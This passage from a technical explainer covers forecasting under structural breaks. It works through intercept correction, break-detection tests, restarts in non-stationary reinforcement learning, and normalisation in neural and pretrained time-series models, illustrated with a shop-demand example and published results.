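| Unemployment | Vector autoregression with terms for past breaks | 0.790 | 1.129 |
| Unemployment | Equilibrium-correction model | 1.078 | 1.366 |

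For GDP growth, correction cut the autoregression's average error from −1.1 points to −0.1. The standard deviation of the errors also fell, from about 1.2 points to just under 1.0, although in theory correction should increase it when errors are independent. A likely reason is that growth collapsed and recovered over several quarters, so large errors came in runs and each one helped predict the next.

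The random walk forecast had almost no bias either, but its RMSFE was 1.614, only slightly lower than that of the uncorrected autoregression. It was always a quarter behind, as it was in the shop while demand was climbing. The double-differenced device did better, at 1.159. Smoothing over four quarters gave 1.802, which was worse than no correction. Castle and colleagues conclude that the estimates from the original models were still useful, since forecasts that used them tended to beat the simple rules.

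Intercept correction made the unemployment forecasts worse. For the vector autoregression with terms for past breaks, the mean squared error roughly doubled, from 0.62 to 1.27, as it does in the shop when there is no shift.

The results differ because GDP growth went through a location shift, while unemployment did not shift relative to the models. The models linked unemployment to the real interest rate minus the growth rate, and the Bank of England's interest rate cuts largely offset the fall in growth. Economists call this kind of offsetting *co-breaking*. Castle and colleagues add that part-time work, flexible pay and other changes in the labour market limited the rise in unemployment. The models included none of these changes, so the effects of the changes must have roughly cancelled out.

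This explanation was proposed after the results were known, and the unemployment test has only six forecasts. But results from other periods fit it: when unemployment itself shifted, in 1944–49 and 1975–80, break-resistant predictors ranked first. Knowing in advance which kind of period is coming is harder, and Castle and colleagues don't solve that problem. The GDP test also used figures published in July 2011 for the whole period. A forecaster at the time would have had to compute the corrections from preliminary data, which may contain the kind of recording error that correction makes worse.

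Hendry's study of British money demand shows that knowing the cause of a change can make forecasts more accurate than differencing alone. A change in the law in 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts, and people began to hold much more money in them. A model that left out this interest badly underpredicted the growth of money over the next five years. Differencing the same model removed the systematic error. A model that included the interest had forecast errors with a standard deviation of 1.19 per cent, compared with 2.25 per cent for the double-differenced device. However, the model with interest had the advantage of using some current data in its forecasts.

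### Breaks after the forecast

Neither intercept correction nor differencing protects a forecast against a break that happens after the agent makes the forecast. On the evening before the shift, the shop's last error doesn't reflect the new mean, so the forecasts will be equally far below demand on average with or without correction. Correction slightly raises the mean squared error on the first day, from 425 to 450, because it adds the last day's noise.

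The end of a temporary shift is another such break. If mean demand returns to 100, the uncorrected model is immediately right again, but the corrected forecast is 20 units too high for one day. Ignoring noise, correction does worse than no correction if the shift lasts one day, equally well if it lasts two, and better if it lasts three or more.

If the mean keeps moving, the corrected forecast has a small error every day. For example, if the mean rises by 4 units a day, the corrected forecast is always 2 units too low, while the uncorrected forecast's error grows without limit. In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry treat a run of growing errors with the same sign as a warning that the trend has suddenly changed. They first offset the errors with intercept corrections, then replace these with a fitted trend.

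To do better on the first day, an agent would have to forecast the break itself. Castle and colleagues say this requires a predictable break, relevant information before the forecast, and a model that already uses that information. A competitor's announcement that it will close next month could be enough for the shop's manager to forecast the break, but an agent that sees only past sales would learn of the closure from its first large error.

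## How quickly to discard the past

Adding the latest error to the next forecast removes the bias from a location shift within a day, but it also adds that day's noise. Averaging several errors adds less noise but takes longer to correct for a shift. The best weight to give old errors therefore depends on how often the world changes.

### Windows, gains and restarts

In each of the four methods below, the agent keeps its trained model and adds a correction, c, to every forecast for the next day. Each evening it calculates e, the error in the model's uncorrected forecast, and uses e to update c.

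| Method | New correction | Errors it averages |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding window | c + (e − c)/n, where n is the number of errors so far | All, equally |
| Rolling window | c + (e − the error from m days earlier)/m | The last m, equally |
| Exponential weighting (constant gain) | c + g(e − c) | All, with weights that shrink by a factor of 1 − g for each day of age |
| Restart | As for the expanding window, but n starts again at 1 when a test detects a break | All since the last detected break |

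The expanding window adjusts very slowly after a break because it takes a plain average. With a rolling window of m days, the bias falls in equal steps. It is 20(1 − k/m) once the agent has seen k errors from after the shift, and it reaches zero when k equals m. The variance of the forecast error is 25(1 + 1/m), because the error contains tomorrow's noise and the average noise of the m past days. With a constant gain g, the bias is 20(1 − g)ᵏ and the variance settles at 25(1 + g/(2 − g)), so a gain of 0.4 has the same variance as a four-day window. The table gives the mean squared errors.

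| Errors seen since the shift | Window of 1 | Window of 4 | Gain of 0.4 | Restart on the right date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 431 | 431 | 425 |
| 1 | 50 | 256 | 175 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 131 | 83 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 50 | 56 | 50 | 33 |
| 4 | 50 | 31 | 38 | 31 |
| Many | 50 | 31 | 31 | 25 |

Over the first four days after the shift, the four-day window's squared errors total 275 more than the one-day window's. On all other days, its squared error averages about 19 less. The four-day window therefore has the lower total squared error if shifts of this size are at least 19 days apart.

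If such shifts come every N days, the gain with the lowest average squared error solves

N × g² + 16g = 16,

where 16 is the squared ratio of the bias (20) to the standard deviation of the noise (5). The best gain is 0.58 for shifts every 20 days, 0.33 for every 100 days and 0.12 for every 1,000 days. A developer who fixes the gain before deployment is therefore guessing how often the world will change.

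A restart avoids this compromise, because the agent can average a long record while conditions are stable and a short one after a break. But it is sometimes better to wait before restarting. After a rise of only 8 units, correcting by a single error does more harm than good, and a restart helps only once the agent has two new errors. It then lowers the mean squared error from 41 to 37.5. A false alarm also reduces accuracy, because the agent discards a good record.

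### One large error, three explanations

Suppose demand has been at its old mean of 100, and tonight the till shows 120. The trained model forecasts 110 for tomorrow, and full correction raises the forecast to 130. Which forecast is better depends on why the till shows 120.

| Cause | Average demand tomorrow | Plain forecast of 110 | Corrected forecast of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The till is wrong and demand was 100 | 100 | 10 too high | 30 too high |
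| A coach party came | 110 | Right | 20 too high |
| The mean has moved to 140 | 130 | 20 too low | Right |

No window or gain gives the right forecast in all three cases, because these rules respond to an error of 20 in the same way whatever caused it.

Another day of data is usually enough to identify the cause. If the agent keeps using the plain forecast, its next error averages −10 after a recording error, 0 after a coach party and +20 after a break, with noise of 5 units. However, if there was a break, waiting means making a second bad forecast.

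A sequential test applies this reasoning every day. In one standard version, the CUSUM test, the agent keeps a running total. Each evening it adds the day's error minus a fixed allowance, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. It declares a break when the total passes a threshold. With an allowance of 10 and a threshold of 15, an error of 20 brings the total to 10. If the cause was a recording error or a coach party, the total returns to zero the next evening. If it was a break, a second error of 20 brings the total to 20, and the agent restarts. A second total with the signs reversed detects falls in demand.

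These settings would almost never detect the smaller rise of 8 units, which causes an average error of 4. An allowance of 2 and a threshold of 25 would detect it in about 12 days on average, with a false alarm roughly every 400 days. Raising the threshold to 35 makes false alarms about a fifth as frequent but lengthens the average delay to about 17 days.

Econometricians have also developed many tests for finding breaks in a complete sample, which *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews. A common test for a single break at an unknown date calculates a likelihood ratio for each date, except those close to either end of the sample, and takes the largest. The ratio measures how much better the data fit two sets of parameters, one for each side of the date, than a single set. If the test leaves out 5 per cent of a 400-day record at each end, it can't date a break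 to the last 20 days, which matter most for tomorrow's forecast. Such tests are more useful for finding old breaks in training data.

### British inflation from 2021

The prices behind British inflation changed trend several times after the pandemic, so a correction for a single shift in the mean would not have been enough. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, propose a method that uses successive errors to identify the kind of change:

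1. After a significant error, the forecaster adds an impulse indicator to the model. This is a variable that equals 1 in that month and 0 in all others. Its coefficient absorbs the whole error, so the month doesn't distort the model's other estimates, and the next forecast continues the old trend.
2. If the next error is small, the first was probably an outlier or a recording error. If it is larger and has the same sign, the trend has probably changed, and the forecaster adds a second indicator.
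3. The forecaster tests whether a shift in level, a new straight trend or a new logarithmic trend makes the indicators unnecessary. The chosen term then stays in the model, and the forecaster watches for the next large error.

The logarithmic trend rises steeply at first and then flattens. In April 2021, prices were 0.7 per cent higher than forecast. Dividing this error by log 2 gives a coefficient of 1.0 per cent. Prices should then be 1.0 × log 3, or 1.1 per cent, above the old trend in May, and 1.4 per cent above it in June. A single error is therefore enough to estimate the new trend, and the second can be used to check the estimate.

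Castle and colleagues applied the method to the logarithm of the consumer price index, including owner-occupiers' housing costs. They first used a search program that considered a change in the trend's slope in every month and kept only those significant at the 0.01 per cent level. It found ten changes between 2010 and March 2021. Starting from this trend, they then moved through the data one month at a time and found four more breaks.

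| Large errors | New term | Forecasts up to | RMSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May 2021 | Logarithmic trend | September 2021 | 0.15% |
| October and November 2021 | Straight trend from August 2021 | March 2022 | 0.40% |
| April and May 2022 | Logarithmic trend | September 2023 | 0.47% |
| October 2023 | Logarithmic trend | August 2024 | 0.43% for the last five months |

There were only seven large errors in about three years, during which annual inflation peaked at over 9 per cent. The forecasts from spring 2022 extended up to 16 months ahead and followed inflation through its peak and the first eight monthly falls. Castle and colleagues acknowledge that this accuracy is partly arithmetic, since annual inflation tends to fall once the previous year's jump in prices enters the comparison. The model also failed a statistical test over this long period, and it overpredicted prices from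 July 2023.

These results make the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers worked in hindsight and dated the second break to August 2021 by looking at a graph. Their main comparison is with the same trend model without corrections, which was bound to do badly once the trend changed. They cite RMSFEs of 2.3 and 1.7 percentage points for a random walk and an autoregression, but those figures are for quarterly forecasts over a different period. The study doesn't show whether the method would have beaten a simple differenced model.

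Their simulations of 10,000 artificial series, each with 80 observations before a change in trend, give a fairer idea of its speed. If growth per period changed by at least four times the standard deviation of the noise, the first impulse indicator was significant more than 90 per cent of the time. A change half as large took two observations to detect as reliably, and almost any change was easy to detect after four or five. When there was no break, adding a new trend made the forecasts slightly worse, especially if the forecaster estimated it from a single observation.

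### When a break can be forecast

Every method so far waits for at least one large error. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list six conditions for forecasting the break itself:

1. The break is predictable, which requires causes that precede it.
2. Information about those causes exists.
3. The forecaster has this information at the forecast origin.
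4. The forecasting model uses it.
5. There is a workable method for choosing the right model.
6. The forecasts are accurate enough to be useful, and the forecaster can measure their uncertainty accurately.

The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 illustrates the conditions. Stress had built up in a fault before the earthquake that caused the tsunami, but no information useful for predicting the earthquake was available then. Once the wave was moving, devices like those in the Pacific could have warned coastal areas, but the Indian Ocean had none. For the financial crisis of 2007–10, some of the information existed, such as the growth of sub-prime loans and high leverage. Other information, including massive off-balance-sheet loans, came to light only later. The decision to let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt could also have gone the other way.

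Castle, Fawcett and Hendry distinguish the normal forces that move a variable from the drivers of breaks, which may be legal, political or technological. In the shop, past sales and prices describe the normal forces, while a competitor's notice of closure is a driver of a break. An agent that reads the notice may still fail the last two conditions, because its records may not contain an earlier closure from which to estimate the effect. A forecast can also prevent the break if people act on it. The three economists admitted they had no clear-cut economic example of success.

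### Detecting changes in untried actions

While the agent isn't cutting prices, the shop's forecast errors don't reveal a change in how customers respond to price cuts. Reinforcement learning theorists therefore measure the reward an agent misses instead of its forecast errors.

*Dynamic regret* is the sum, over all rounds, of the difference between the expected reward of each round's best policy and the reward the agent obtained. Ordinary, or static, regret compares the agent with one fixed policy, which can be an easy standard to meet when the environment changes. A *variation budget* is an upper limit on the total change in the environment. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts changes in rewards and transition probabilities separately.

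A leading result for an unknown amount of change comes from Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*. Let T be the number of rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1, and let L be one more than the number of changes. Let Δ be the total amount of change, where each change counts as the largest shift in any policy's expected reward. In most of the settings they study, dynamic regret is at most of the order of

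min{√(LT), Δ^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + √T},

ignoring logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. No algorithm can achieve a better order, even if it knows L and Δ.

With 10,000 rounds and one change, the first expression is about 141. Wei and Luo report that earlier methods with fixed windows, fixed discounting or periodic restarts achieved at best an order of L^(1/3) × T^(2/3), which is about 585 in this case. These methods keep discarding data even when nothing has changed. The second expression is more useful when there are many small changes. For a thousand changes of 0.001 each, the first expression is 3,164 and the second is 564.

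The MASTER algorithm runs copies of an ordinary learning algorithm over randomly scheduled intervals of different lengths. At any moment, it follows the active copy with the shortest interval. New copies try options that an older copy had given up on. MASTER restarts everything if a copy receives far more than the highest reward that seemed possible, which suggests that some option has improved. It also restarts if rewards fall well short of the algorithm's predictions.

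The bound omits large constants. In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) proved that MASTER's tests cannot detect any change in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion rounds, or 39 years at one decision per second. For runs of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds, the bound allows a loss of more than 1 per round, although an agent can never lose more than that. In their simulations of choices among a few options with abrupt changes, algorithms that restarted when a quickest change detection test found a change did consistently better than MASTER. These tests, which include CUSUM, are designed to detect a change with the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms.

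Gerogiannis and colleagues also point out that restarts can't keep regret low when the environment changes steadily. If the environment changes by at least a fixed amount every round, Δ grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret of even the best algorithm.

More recent theory separates the reward an agent loses while estimating rewards from the reward it loses by checking for change. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that less noisy rewards reduce the first loss but don't remove the second, because an option may improve while the agent isn't choosing it. Even with accurate sales records, the shop still needs to try a price cut occasionally. An agent also loses reward when it doesn't know the variation budget. With A options and no noise, a single policy that must do well for every possible budget loses at least on the order of (T/A)^(1/4) against policies designed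 for a known budget.

World models have a related problem with old data. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, bound the error of a learned model by the sum of two terms:

- The first is a multiple of the model's own standard deviation, which falls as the agent collects relevant data.
- The second is a multiple of the total change in the dynamics over the period from which the agent has kept data.

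The model's standard deviation doesn't include the second term. Similarly, after 400 old days and 100 new ones, the shop's average of 108 is 32 units too low, but an agent that assumes no change would calculate a standard error of about half a unit. An agent that relies on this standard error would be confident in a badly outdated estimate.

Iten and colleagues therefore delete all data at regular intervals or keep only a recent window of it. They tested both rules on a simulated pendulum whose controller suddenly lost much of its available force. Agents using either rule recovered, but one that trained on all past data did not. The designer still has to choose the interval or window length in advance, as with the gain in the shop example.

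### Choosing policies by their expected future performance

If change is gradual, discarding old data can waste information about where things are heading. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, presented an algorithm, Prognosticator, that extrapolates the performance of policies:

1. It estimates what a candidate policy would have earned in each past episode, by giving more weight to actions that the candidate would have chosen more often than the policy in use at the time.
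2. It fits a curve to these estimates over time and extends the curve to the next few episodes.
3. It adjusts the policy to increase the forecast reward.

Suppose one pricing policy would have earned 10 pounds in each of the last three weeks, while another would have earned 5, 7 and 9. Any ordinary average favours the first policy, even one that gives most weight to the latest week. A straight line fitted to the second policy's earnings forecasts 11 pounds for next week. This forecast weights the three weeks by −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3, so lower earnings in the first week raise it. The double-differenced device similarly gives the latest week a weight of 2 and the week before a weight of −1. Both methods amplify noise. If the weekly estimates have independent errors with equal variance, the variance of the three-week forecast is seven times that of a plain average.

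Chandak and colleagues compared Prognosticator with an algorithm that learned only from the newest data and another that gave all past data equal weight. The tasks were insulin dosing for simulated patients, recommending items to users with seasonal tastes and reaching a moving target. In the recommendation and target tasks, the other two algorithms' performance fell quickly as the environments changed faster, while Prognosticator's declined less. In the insulin task, only a version of Prognosticator that reduced the variance of its estimates did well. The experiments were small by current standards, and the researchers reported results from the best of 2,000 settings for each algorithm, which a deployed agent couldn't try out in advance.

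The method assumes that conditions change smoothly, without abrupt breaks, and that the change doesn't depend on the agent's actions. If a policy's weekly earnings jump from 5 to 9 and stay there, a line fitted to 5, 5 and 9 forecasts 10.3, which is too high.

*Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) forecasts the environment instead of each policy's earnings. The agent predicts the next value of a changing parameter from its last few noisy observations, then finds a good policy for the predicted environment. This requires that the parameter fully describe the change and that the agent observe it after every episode. In the shop, the parameter could be mean demand, which the agent can estimate from each day's sales. Customers' response to price cuts would not qualify unless the agent kept cutting prices.

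## Neural forecasters with built-in corrections

Many neural forecasters have a correction built in, whereas intercept corrections and restarts are added to a model after it has been trained. The program subtracts an estimate of the current level from a window of recent data before passing it to the network, then adds the estimate back to the network's output. The forecast then contains no stored mean that could go out of date. How fast it recovers from a location shift depends on how the program estimates the level.

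### Subtracting the last value

NLinear is a forecaster with a single linear layer. It comes from work by Zeng and colleagues in 2023, which Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite as evidence that such simple models can outperform elaborate Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If x₁ to x_L are the last L observations and x_L is today's, its forecast is

forecast = x_L + w₁(x₁ − x_L) + … + w_{L−1}(x_{L−1} − x_L).

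Training sets the weights w separately for each horizon. The forecast also includes a constant, which is about zero for a series without a trend. Adding 40 units to every observation in the window leaves the differences unchanged and raises the forecast by 40, so a location shift that was complete before the window began causes no bias.

Two break-resistant predictors are special cases of this formula. If all the weights are zero, it gives the random walk forecast. If the weight on yesterday's difference is −R and the others are zero, it gives today + R(today − yesterday), which is the differenced model and so the same as an intercept correction.

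But training on stable data gives NLinear different weights from the differenced model's. For a two-day window and the shop's old process, the best weight on yesterday's difference is (1 − r)/2, or 0.25. The forecast is then 0.75 times today's demand plus 0.25 times yesterday's, whereas the differenced model uses 1.5 and −0.5. Yesterday's demand gets a positive weight because it helps to estimate the mean when demand is stable, but just after a shift it pulls the forecast back towards the old level. The errors on the first four days are 20, 15, 7.5 and 3.75 units, compared with 20, 0, 0 and 0 for the differenced model. NLinear would learn weights closer to differencing only if its training data contained frequent shifts.

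### Normalising the window

Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2021, subtracts the mean of the window, m, and divides by its standard deviation, s. If g is the network, the forecast is

forecast = m + s × g((x − m)/s).

The original version also applies a learned scale and offset to the normalised values, and reverses both before adding the mean back.

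Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, prove that this correction makes the forecast follow a change in level or scale. If every value in the window is multiplied by a positive number a and then increased by b, m becomes am + b and s becomes as. The network's input doesn't change, so the forecast is also multiplied by a and increased by b. If a is 1 and the outcomes also rise by b, the forecast error stays the same, however large b is.

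The proof doesn't cover a shift inside the window. Suppose the network has learned the shop's persistence, so that g returns half of the last normalised value. The scale s cancels, and the forecast becomes

m + 0.5 × (today − m).

This is the shop's original rule with the window's mean in place of 100. Its bias is (1 − r) times the gap between the new mean and m. If half the window is at 100 and half at 140, m is 120 and the forecast is 10 units too low. RevIN is therefore more like the rolling-window correction than differencing, because its bias shrinks gradually as new data fill the window.

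Real networks are not linear, so s also affects the forecast. In the half-and-half window, s rises from about 5.8 to 21, which shrinks ordinary daily variation in the network's input to just over a quarter of its usual size. A network trained on windows containing steps might recognise the pattern and forecast from the new level. Without such training, its response is hard to predict.

Normalisation also removes useful information. If a festival raises demand to 130 for a whole window, a model that uses the long-run mean of 100 will forecast 115 for the next day, while the normalised model forecasts 130.

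### Correcting a frozen model

A third option is to leave the network's parameters alone and train a small module on its output during use. The simplest module adds a single number, c, to each forecast. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error changes it to

new c = c + g × (outcome − corrected forecast),

where g is now the learning rate. This is the constant-gain correction under another name, and with g at 1 it is the ordinary intercept correction. Larger modules can also rescale the forecast, but one error can't show whether the level or the scale has changed. If the frozen model forecasts 110 and demand is 130, adding 20 and multiplying by 1.18 fit equally well, yet they would give 80 and 71 for a day on which the frozen model forecasts 60.

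The table compares the bias of these methods in the shop. NLinear uses the ten-day weights that were best for the old process, and RevIN uses the linear network described above.

| Days seen since the shift | NLinear, 10 days | RevIN, 10 days | Frozen model with module, gain 0.4 | Differenced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 18.3 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 0 |
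| 5 | 11.7 | 11.9 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mean squared error after settling | 27 | 27 | 31 | 50 |

The two built-in corrections barely worsen the forecasts in stable periods, when the best possible figure is 25, but they take about ten days to work after a shift. None of the methods helps on the first day, because the shift came after that day's forecast was made.

### Where the break falls

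*SynForecast* shows how much the timing of a shift matters. The researchers generated panels of 300 artificial monthly series with 144 observations each. They then used the same random seeds to make copies containing one level shift of three times the series' median standard deviation. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions. AutoETS uses the whole history before the forecast period, NHITS uses only the 18 observations before it, and Seasonal Naive repeats the values of the 12 months before it.

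The error measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the average absolute error by the average error of a seasonal naive forecast on the past data. The table gives the increase in MASE caused by the shift, averaged over five repetitions.

| Position of the shift | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the forecasts | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| 36 months before | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
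| 18 months before | 0.000 | 0.078 | 0.334 |
| 6 months before | 1.140 | 0.150 | 1.393 |
| 1 month before | 1.620 | 1.441 | 1.903 |
| 6 months into the forecasts | 1.140 | 1.280 | 1.333 |
| MASE without a shift | 1.012 | 0.807 | 0.716 |

The number of wrong forecasts explains the first column. When the shift comes six months before the forecasts, half of the repeated year is at the old level, so 12 of the 18 forecasts are wrong. When it comes one month before, 17 are wrong. The two increases, 1.140 and 1.620, are in almost exactly the ratio of 12 to 17.

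NHITS was the most accurate method without a shift, but a shift six months before the forecasts increased its error more than either other method's. AutoETS made much better use of the same six months of new data, though the old level still slightly affected its forecasts. The result for NHITS at 18 months is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.229. The software's developers ran the experiment and tested one small network, so the results are only weak evidence about large pretrained models.

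*SynForecast* also compared ways of normalising hourly data for a version of NHITS trained only on artificial series. When scaling was based on each series' whole history, the model's error grew from 2.4 to 5.4 times that of Seasonal Naive as the history got longer, even though the network always received just the last 48 hours. Scaling each window separately stopped the growth and cut the error by 11 to 65 per cent. When the training data included daily cycles, however, whole-history scaling did better for the shortest histories and window scaling did better for the longest.

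### Pretrained models on simulated breaks

A pretrained forecaster learns from a large collection of series and then forecasts new ones without further training. TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, has about 330 million parameters and uses a form of reversible instance normalisation. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared its 12-step-ahead forecasts with those of classical methods on 7,200 simulated series from nine known processes.

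One of the processes has a slowly drifting level that jumps by ten standard deviations of the noise 70 per cent of the way through the data. The table gives the average MASE over 200 series of each length. AutoARIMA chooses an autoregressive model automatically.

| Observations | Random walk | AutoETS | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.801 | 0.766 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| 48 | 0.947 | 0.869 | 0.925 | 0.825 |
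| 96 | 1.006 | 0.905 | 0.920 | 0.865 |
| 200 | 0.934 | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.844 |

TimesFM-3 did best at two of the four lengths, though the differences from AutoETS are small. A forecast that returned to the window's mean would have missed the new level by about 14 units, since the jump was 20 units. With 96 observations, TimesFM-3's average error works out to roughly 2 units. Its network must therefore do more than the linear version of RevIN, and in effect it forecasts from the new level. This may be because the model's training data included artificial series with level shifts, but Ebrahim and colleagues could not measure how much that helped.

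The jump also widened the classical methods' forecast intervals by inflating their estimates of the noise. These intervals were meant to contain 80 per cent of outcomes but contained 97 to nearly 100 per cent. TimesFM-3's intervals contained 83 to 89 per cent and were about half as wide.

The same study found a serious failure at longer horizons. One process grows along an S-shaped curve, and in the longest series it had flattened near 200 when the forecasts began. TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128 over the next 48 steps. Its MASE was 8.37, compared with 1.11 for a random walk. Two other pretrained models, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2, also forecast a decline that didn't happen, for unknown reasons.

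Ebrahim and colleagues tested the methods on real data that the model could not have memorised. Every method forecast 101 monthly American economic series for the 18 months from January 2025. AutoARIMA had an average MASE of 0.540 and TimesFM-3 had 0.607, a difference that was not statistically significant. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average because it extended recent movements, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates, much too far. The double-differenced device makes the same kind of mistake when growth slows.

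### Large shifts that do little harm

Bishi and colleagues tested whether the size of a shift predicts how much it worsens forecasts. They used two frozen models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, on three sets of road-traffic data from 1,248 sensors. Each forecast covered 12 steps and used the previous 512 readings. The researchers compared weekends with weekdays, off-peak with peak hours, and sensors in one area with those elsewhere. They measured the size of each shift as the average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution of readings into the other.

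In 14 of the 18 comparisons, the error under the shift was no higher. The San Diego data, which count vehicles per 15 minutes, gave the clearest mismatch:

| Shift | Size | Change in Chronos-2's error | Change in TimesFM's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday to weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |
| Peak to off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |

Normalisation explains part of this. A fall in traffic volume produces a large measured shift, but normalisation removes it before the data reach the network. Normalisation does not correct for a change in the daily pattern, which can leave the overall distribution nearly unchanged.

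Some of these shifts are not entirely harmless, though. Off-peak traffic is easier for everyone to forecast, and even a plain historical average had a smaller error then. When Bishi and colleagues measured accuracy relative to that average, the correlation between the size of a shift and its harm was about zero instead of negative. Chronos-2's percentage error rose by 63 per cent off-peak because traffic flow is low then. Weekends and rush hours also come round regularly, so the study is better evidence about recurring conditions than about lasting breaks.

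Chronos-2's weekend failure occurred almost entirely on Saturdays, when its error rose by 67 per cent, compared with 2 per cent on Sundays. A likely reason is that its input window of 512 quarter-hours covers just over five days, so it contains little or no earlier weekend traffic on a Saturday but includes Saturday's traffic on a Sunday.

One of several remedies the researchers tried was an online module that took a gradient step on each input window before forecasting. Unlike an intercept correction, it didn't use the errors of past forecasts. The module had learned how to adapt from weekday data, and it lowered the weekday loss by 13.1 per cent but raised the weekend loss by 8.3 per cent. The average weekend error rose from 26.14 to 27.80 vehicles.

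Adding window normalisation to Graph WaveNet, a network trained specifically for traffic, didn't solve the problem either. The gap between its weekday and weekend errors narrowed from 43 to 26 per cent, but its weekend error was 27.85, compared with 24.67 for a version trained only on weekdays with ordinary normalisation. A model's error can therefore rise by a smaller percentage after a shift even though its forecasts are worse.

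Information about the weekend improved weekend forecasts. A rule that used Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends had a weekend error of 21.57. Graph WaveNet's weekend error was 15.35 after training on a random sample that included weekends, compared with 29.27 after training on a weekday sample of the same size.

### Time-to-recovery

Average error over a fixed test set doesn't show how quickly a forecaster adapts. Dai and colleagues therefore propose *time-to-recovery*, the number of steps a model needs after a break to return to its earlier error. If the break occurs at time t, and E(t + k) is the error k steps later,

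time-to-recovery = the smallest k ≥ 1 for which E(t + k) ≤ the model's average error in a stable period before the break.

The idea is useful, but this definition has three weaknesses, which the shop illustrates.

An agent counts as recovered on the first day its error is no larger than the pre-break average, so it can qualify by luck. Before the break, the shop's average absolute error is 4 units. If mean demand rises by 8, the uncorrected forecast is 4 units too low on average, but noise brings the error down to 4 or less on about 45 per cent of days. The agent therefore "recovers" after 2.2 days on average without having changed anything. An agent that knew the new mean would take 1.7 days on average.

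Averaging the error over many series removes the effect of chance, but then requiring a return to the pre-shift error is too strict. The differenced model eliminates the bias from a 40-unit shift after one day, but its average absolute error stays at 5.6 units rather than returning to 4. That is still far better than the error of about 20 without correction. In the SynForecast experiment, AutoETS was still slightly above its pre-break error after 72 months, while NHITS had almost fully recovered. Yet six months after the shift, AutoETS had a much lower total MASE than NHITS (0.96 versus 2.11).

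The measure also favors models that were already inaccurate before the break, because a high earlier error is easy to match. A fairer version would average over many breaks, allow some tolerance, and report the errors before and after recovery along with the recovery time.

### The case against universal models

Dai and colleagues use time-to-recovery as part of a broader argument against pretrained forecasters meant for every kind of time series. They argue that heartbeats, share prices and factory sensor readings have only a data format in common, unlike images, which share physical regularities, or texts, which share a language, so a universal model must average over incompatible processes. They favour separate models for related fields, such as electricity load and traffic, and a system that uses outside information to choose the forecasting model.

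Their main example is the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. They say it could come from a random walk with an upward drift or from a controlled system approaching a target of 10, and that a model can't distinguish the two from the numbers alone. But their equation for the controlled system can't produce this sequence, because its steps shrink as it nears the target. After 1 and 2, the next value would be 2.9. Noise could still make the two processes hard to distinguish over five points, but it would often be much easier over the hundreds of points that current models accept.

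They also argue that a model using only past values cannot predict the effect of an outside event it doesn't observe. This is correct, but it applies equally to a small model trained on a single series. The argument supports giving forecasters more information, as the weekend rule did, and isn't a specific objection to pretraining.

The simulations give pretrained models some support. Across all nine processes and four series lengths, TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times the best method's, while every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best method's in at least one case. The largest of these gaps were on series with only two seasonal cycles. But the four other pretrained models that Ebrahim and colleagues tested had worst-case errors between 2.18 and 3.06 times the best method's, so the result applies to only one model, at horizons of up to two years of monthly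 data.

Pretraining seems most valuable when there is little relevant history, as is the case just after a break. Ebrahim and colleagues cut 1,000 real monthly series to their last 24 observations. On these shortened series, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.046, compared with 1.096 for the best classical method. With full histories, the leading methods were within 2 per cent of one another. However, some of the models may have been trained on these series, and *SynForecast* found that AutoETS beat small pretrained networks on short monthly and quarterly histories.

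Dai and colleagues accept that pretrained models are useful for series with no history, but point out that many industrial systems have continuous records, and that a small model trained on such a record can do better. After a large break, most of the record may describe a process that no longer exists. A pretrained model could then provide the forecasts until there is enough new data to train a small one.

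## What a planner must know about cause and effect

A pretrained forecaster that adjusts to a new level of demand can estimate the shop's sales tomorrow if the agent carries on as before. To decide whether to cut the price, a planner also needs to know how much a cut would change sales. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. In *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts*, Hendry and Mizon (2001) give the example of a model of taxes and benefits that may correctly predict how a new tax rate will change revenue, yet forecast total revenue badly when consumer spending shifts. In *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure*, Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016) use Apollo 13 as an example. After an oxygen tank exploded, the forecast of the spacecraft's arrival on the Moon was badly wrong, but NASA used the same physics and algorithms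 to bring the astronauts home.

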